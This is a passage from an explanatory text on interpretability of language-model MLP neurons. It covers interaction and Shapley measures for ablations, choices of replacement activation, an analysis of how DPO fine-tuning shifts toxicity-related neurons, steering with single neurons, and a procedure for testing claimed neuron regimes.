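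The score rates each component separately, which is a weakness for studying groups. Two neurons whose contributions always cancel in the later neuron's input would both score highly, even though removing both would not change that input. Many weak contributions that always rise and fall together would each score low, even if their sum matters. The experiment shows that the selected components are sufficient, but not that each is necessary or that they work as a unit.

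### How far do the groups coincide?

The evidence on whether different criteria pick out the same neurons is patchy. Groups based on reading weights only partly match groups based on activity. In the MoEfication study, one selector represented each group by the reading weights of a single randomly chosen member. With this selector, T5-Large scored 68.5 per cent on MNLI when neurons were grouped by joint activation, 36.4 per cent when they were grouped by similar reading weights, and 36.3 per cent when they were grouped at random. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33 per cent. Joint-activation and reading-weight groups worked equally well with a trained selector, so the large difference here suggests that the two methods group the neurons differently.

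Knittel and Pfister found that the agreement also varies between models. In GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, a ranking based only on the match between output vectors and reading weights worked almost as well as their full score. In GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, adding the variation in activity made a visible difference.

Similar output vectors are a poor guide to which neurons are active together. In GPT-2 Small's last MLP, the exception neuron writes in nearly the same direction as the consensus neurons but is active mainly when they are not. Neurons with dissimilar effects can also work together. Among GPT-2 Large's weekday neurons, the core promotes all seven days while Tuesday's exclusive neurons suppress six of them, and the model adds both effects to produce "Tuesday".

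The three neurons for "red" suggest why a fixed division of the layer may never match all these criteria. They work together on one word, but each is also active in contexts unrelated to red. Neurons can therefore act as a group on some tokens without forming a permanent module.

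## How can joint effects be told apart from separate ones?

Two neurons can seem unimportant when we ablate them one at a time and still be essential together. In other cases, ablating either neuron alone changes the output, but ablating both makes no difference. To tell these cases apart, we have to compare the effect of ablating both neurons with the effects of ablating each alone.

### The interaction of two groups

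Choose a measure of the model's output, such as the logit of one word, and let E(A) be the amount by which it falls when we ablate group A. The interaction of groups A and B is

I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

If I is zero, the effects add up. If I is positive, removing both groups does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, because each can partly compensate for the loss of the other. If I is negative, removing both does less damage than that sum, because the separate effects overlap. This happens, for example, when A acts through B, so that removing either one breaks the same path.

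| | Neurons that back each other up | Neurons that cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Word's logit in the intact model | 3.0 | 5 |
| Without A | 2.9 | 3 |
| Without B | 2.9 | 7 |
| Without both | 0 | 5 |
| E(A), E(B) | 0.1, 0.1 | 2, −2 |
| E(A and B) | 3.0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 2.8 | 0 |

Ranking neurons by single ablations would miss the first pair. In the second pair, one neuron raises the logit by 2 and the other lowers it by 2. They cancel completely, but their interaction is zero because their effects add. The interaction therefore doesn't detect cancellation. To detect it, we have to compare the joint effect with the sizes of the separate effects.

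*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that back each other up. These neurons, in six layers, make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The paper uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities move from the original, with zero meaning no change. Setting any one of the six neurons to zero caused almost no divergence, but zeroing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an". Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

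The same six layers contain about 86,000 other MLP neurons. When Shilov and colleagues zeroed those but kept the six neurons, along with four that matter on many kinds of text, the median divergence was only 0.053. When they zeroed the six as well, it was 3.15, which is less than when they zeroed the six alone. The other neurons therefore seem to push the prediction the wrong way once the six are gone.

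Whole layers can interact too. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) applies the interaction formula to the early MLPs of GPT-2 Small on the greater-than task, where the model completes the end year of a war. The measure is the average logit of the valid year endings minus that of the others. If these MLPs only formed a chain, ablating an early one would remove part of the later ones' input, and every interaction would be negative. The interactions are negative between MLP 0 and each of MLPs 1 to 3, and between MLP 1 and MLP 3. But MLP 2 has positive interactions with both MLP 1 and MLP 3, so it partly compensates for each of them. The formula gives only the net effect of chain dependence and compensation, so a pair with a negative interaction could still involve some compensation.

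### Interactions that come from the softmax

Neurons whose effects add exactly in the logits can appear to interact if we measure probabilities instead. Suppose A and B each add 2 to a word's log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the combined probability of all other words. The table compares a context where the word is very likely with one where it is less likely.

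| | Log odds, likely word | Probability | Log odds, less likely word | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4 | 98.2% | 0 | 50.0% |
| One neuron removed | 2 | 88.1% | −2 | 11.9% |
| Both removed | 0 | 50.0% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Interaction | 0 | +28 points | 0 | −28 points |

The softmax flattens out near 0 and 1, so a neuron's effect on a probability depends on how close that probability already is to either end. This makes the same two neurons seem to back each other up in the first context and to depend on each other in the second, although they do neither. Loss and perplexity have a similar problem.

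The difference between two words' logits is taken before the softmax, but it still depends on σ, the divisor in the final normalisation. Measuring the interaction twice, once with σ held fixed and once with σ recomputed, shows how much of it comes from the normalisation.

### Sharing out an effect among many neurons

Testing neurons in pairs can miss a joint effect. Suppose any one of three neurons can keep a logit at 3 by itself. Removing one or two of them changes nothing, so all the pairwise interactions are zero, but removing all three lowers the logit.

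Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members, take account of every combination. Imagine removing the neurons one after another. Neuron i's Shapley value is the extra drop in the output when it is removed, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [E(i and the neurons removed before it) − E(the neurons removed before it)]

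The values always add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Each of the three neurons in the example gets 1. In a group of two, each neuron gets its separate effect plus half the interaction. The two backup neurons in the first table therefore get 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.5 each, and the two that cancel keep their separate effects of 2 and −2.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical because the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, and for the 3,072 neurons in one GPT-2 Small MLP, the number of subsets has 925 digits. Researchers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but 100 orders of those 3,072 neurons still take about 307,000 ablations for each prompt. Grouping the neurons first requires fewer ablations, but the result then depends on the grouping.

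Shapley values also discard information. Two neurons that each add 1.5 independently get the same values as the two that back each other up, so it's worth reporting the interactions as well.

### What replaces the activation?

An ablation has to put something in place of the neuron's activation, and the usual choices answer different questions:

- Zero ablation removes the neuron's whole contribution.
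- Mean ablation substitutes the neuron's average activation over some set of texts, which leaves its typical contribution in place.
- Resampling substitutes the activation that the neuron had on another input.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters most for neurons that are always active. Suppose one neuron's activation stays between 2.8 and 3.2, with an average of 3, while another's is 5 on 2 per cent of tokens and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.1. On a token where their activations are 3.2 and 5, zero ablation removes the full amounts, while mean ablation lowers them by 0.2 and 4.9. The two methods nearly agree for the rarely active neuron, but for the steady one, zero ablation mostly removes a constant that the rest of the model adapted to during training.

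Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were among the most important in their layers on more than 20 per cent of prompts. When they test a small group of neurons by zeroing the rest of the layer, they leave these neurons in place, because the group might otherwise fail only for lack of these neurons' constant contribution. GPT-2 Small's consensus neurons, which are active on most tokens, raise the same problem.

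Ablating a group of neurons can produce a combination of activations that never occurs in the model. Suppose that on every token exactly one of two neurons is active, always at 3, and each is active half the time. Mean ablation sets both to 1.5, which never happens in the model. Resampling both from the same other token gives a combination that does occur, but resampling them from different tokens may not.

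*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compares these methods, along with one that sets each neuron to its most common value. The table shows how often two models still ranked the correct next token first with a random half of their attention neurons ablated.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% |
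| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resampled | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

The constant replacements all do similar amounts of damage, while resampling does far more. Pochinkov and colleagues took the resampled replacements from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which can push the model into states it doesn't normally enter. The extra damage therefore doesn't mean that resampling reveals more of what the neurons do. Resampling from a closely matched prompt changes much less. In the greater-than study, for example, it gave the same pattern of interactions as mean ablation.

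The ranking also may not apply to MLPs. Most of the attention neurons have activations spread symmetrically around zero, so their mean and most common value are both close to zero. GELU and ReLU make MLP activations lopsided, so the mean, the most common value and zero can differ more.

### When later layers hide an effect

The self-repair experiments showed that later layers respond to an ablation, and their response can create or hide an interaction. Suppose A and B each add 2 to a word's logit, and a later neuron subtracts any excess over 2. In the intact model it subtracts 2, leaving a logit of 2. If we remove only A or only B, it subtracts nothing and the logit is still 2. Removing both brings the logit to zero, so A and B look like backups for each other, with an interaction of 2.

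If we hold the later neuron at its original −2, removing A or B alone lowers the logit by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4, so the interaction is now zero. A and B contribute independently, and the apparent backup comes from the later neuron.

Letting later layers respond measures how much the model's prediction depends on A, while freezing them measures what A adds directly. Both results are valid, and reporting both shows where the compensation happens. In the last MLP layer, the two results differ only because of the final normalisation.

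### How fine-tuning shifts opposed groups

Research on toxic language has produced the most complete accounting of opposed neurons so far. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more likely. Earlier research had suggested that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by making a few "toxic" MLP neurons less active. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation in GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B.

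Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's final residual stream to find a direction that separates toxic from non-toxic comments. They then measured how much each neuron's average contribution along this direction changed during DPO. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons contributed less toxicity afterwards, and the rest contributed more. They sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, named for whether the neuron was toxic-aligned (T) or anti-toxic (A) and whether its activation before DPO was positive (P) or negative (N).

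| Group | Output vector points | Activation before DPO | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Towards toxicity | Positive | Adds less toxicity |
| AN | Away from toxicity | Negative | Adds less toxicity |
| TN | Towards toxicity | Negative | Subtracts more toxicity |
| AP | Away from toxicity | Positive | Subtracts more toxicity |

To find out how much each group matters, they set its activations in the original model to their averages from the DPO model. They then scored the toxicity of the model's responses to 1,199 provocative prompts. The next table gives the fall in toxicity as a share of the fall that DPO itself produced, calculated from their scores. Each "plus" row adds another group to the ones above it.

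| Neurons changed | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic-aligned | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| TP | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| plus AN | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| plus TN | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| plus AP | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Giving the 256 neurons whose output vectors point most strongly towards toxicity their activations from the DPO model reproduces at most a quarter of DPO's effect on toxicity. DPO makes small changes to nearly all the MLP neurons, so no short list of neurons accounts for most of the effect. A list of toxic-aligned neurons also leaves out the AN and AP groups, whose output vectors point away from toxicity. Because the experiment did not set the 256 neurons to zero, it measures their part in DPO's effect, not how much toxicity they cause.

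The table adds the groups in only one order, so its rows don't isolate each group's contribution. In Llama 3.1 8B, the four groups are almost equal in size and reduce the toxic direction by similar amounts, yet the steps in the table are 3, 9, 29 and 44 percentage points. Toxicity scores may respond little to a small shift and strongly to a larger one, in which case whichever group came last would look the most important. Shapley values avoid this problem by averaging each group's contribution over every order. Computing them exactly for four groups takes only 16 combinations, and the table already covers five, counting the unchanged model.

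DPO also doesn't seem to treat toxic and anti-toxic neurons as separate populations. Across all neurons, Yang and colleagues found essentially no correlation between a neuron's change in activation and its alignment with toxicity (0.001 to 0.004). They do report that toxic-aligned neurons became less active and anti-toxic ones more active, but this follows almost automatically from selecting neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. The net reduction in toxicity comes from a slight imbalance among many changes in both directions.

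In GPT-2 Medium and Mistral 7B, the four groups together lowered toxicity more than DPO did, probably because they leave out the neurons that became more toxic. Changing only those neurons raised toxicity in all four models. In GPT-2 Medium it rose from 0.545 to 0.853, but log perplexity nearly doubled, so some of the rise may reflect general damage to the model.

As described, the method holds over half of the MLP neurons constant at their averages, which should harm ordinary predictions, yet log perplexity hardly changed. A control that set the same neurons to their averages from before DPO would show how much of the fall in toxicity comes from the shift in those averages rather than from holding the neurons constant.

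A second experiment supports the distributed account without using any activations from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues changed 55 per cent of the neurons in each group by only 1 per cent, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, though the models became somewhat worse at reproducing Wikipedia sentences. A 1 per cent change to any one of these neurons would be very hard to detect, but the effects of tens of thousands of changes add up when they all reduce toxicity.

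### Being able to switch a behaviour without being needed for it

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) notes that researchers often assess neurons by suppressing them, and it tests amplification instead. The two interventions can give opposite impressions of a neuron's influence. Suppose a rival word trails the leading word by 5 logits, and a neuron that is inactive on this prompt would raise the rival by 0.5 logits for each unit of activation. Setting the neuron to zero changes nothing, but forcing its activation to 12 raises the rival by 6 logits, which is enough to make it win.

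In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) changed the behaviour of two models by pushing the residual stream along the output vector of a single neuron. In Qwen3-4B, pushing along the vector of neuron 347 in layer 25 made the model answer in Chinese on all 12 English test prompts, even when the prompt told it to answer only in English. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing along the vector of neuron 13312 in layer 19 turned addition into multiplication, so that "3 + 4 =" led to "3 × 4 = 12". For each case, Liu also tested ten random neurons from the same layer, matched for how strongly they could push the stream, and none produced the switch.

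The size of the push is important. If we add t times the output vector v to a stream r at right angles to it, the cosine between the new stream and v is

cos θ = g/√(1 + g²), where g = t|v|/|r|

In the unmodified model, the cosine was close to zero. Both behaviours switched reliably at a cosine of roughly 0.3, when the added vector was about 0.3 times as long as the whole stream. At about 0.84, when the added vector was 1.5 times as long, the output degenerated.

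This suggests that neither neuron normally supplies much of what the model relies on for these prompts. But Liu doesn't report removing either one, so they may still be necessary. The language neuron might also matter when the model should answer in Chinese, and testing that would require removing it on Chinese prompts.

The experiments also show why the length of the test matters. At sufficient strength, the language neuron changed the first token the model wrote. The arithmetic neuron's effect did not appear within the first six tokens at any strength Liu tried, and emerged only at the eighth. A test of only the next token would have missed it. Text the model has already written can also prolong an effect. Given an opening in Chinese, Qwen3-4B continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts without any intervention.

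Smaller changes can also switch an answer. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B by factors from 0 to 2. On most questions asking for a state's capital, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. Because these factors range from removing the activation to doubling it, the result is more informative about the neuron's ordinary role than the effect of a push about as large as the whole residual stream.

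### A procedure for testing a claimed regime

The following steps would test whether another model has something like the consensus and exception regimes claimed for GPT-2 Small, without assuming the answer.

1. **Divide the text.** Set aside separate documents for finding the neurons, choosing thresholds and running the final tests. Splitting by token isn't enough, because tokens from one document resemble each other.

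2. **Find the neurons again.** Search every layer for neurons with the claimed activity pattern instead of reusing index numbers from GPT-2 Small. In a gated model, count strong positive and strong negative activations separately.

3. **Fix the definitions in advance.** Decide what counts as active, which tokens belong to each regime and how large an effect would support the claim. Then report how the results change over a range of thresholds. Also check whether tokens fall into two clusters or spread evenly between the extremes, because a gradual change doesn't establish a switch.

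4. **Build matched controls.** Draw many random sets from the same layer, matched for how often the neurons are active, how strongly, and the length of their output vectors. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), for instance, compares its targeted ablations with matched random ones on the same 100 examples. If the search tried many combinations before settling on a group, the control sets should get as many attempts.

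5. **Measure R in each regime.** Calculate the reinforcement ratio from the individual contributions, not from the length of the layer's output. Repeat it with contributions taken from different tokens of the same regime. These shuffled sums preserve each neuron's average contribution, so any difference from them shows coordination on individual tokens. Separate the directions that affect logits from those that mainly change σ.

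6. **Ablate the groups separately and together.** Remove the consensus group, the exception group and both, and calculate the interaction in logit differences as well as in loss. Use zero and mean ablation, and also swap in activations from the other regime. If the regimes have different functions, a group's effect should differ between them by more than the effects of the matched controls do.

7. **Test what sets the regime.** Change a component before the MLP, since neurons in one MLP can't switch each other on, and check whether both the activity pattern and the layer's effect on prediction move from one regime to the other.

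8. **Run the final tests once on the held-out text.** Include a different kind of text from the one used to find the neurons, such as code or conversation, and calculate the margin of error over documents. If several training runs of the model are available, repeat the search in each of them.
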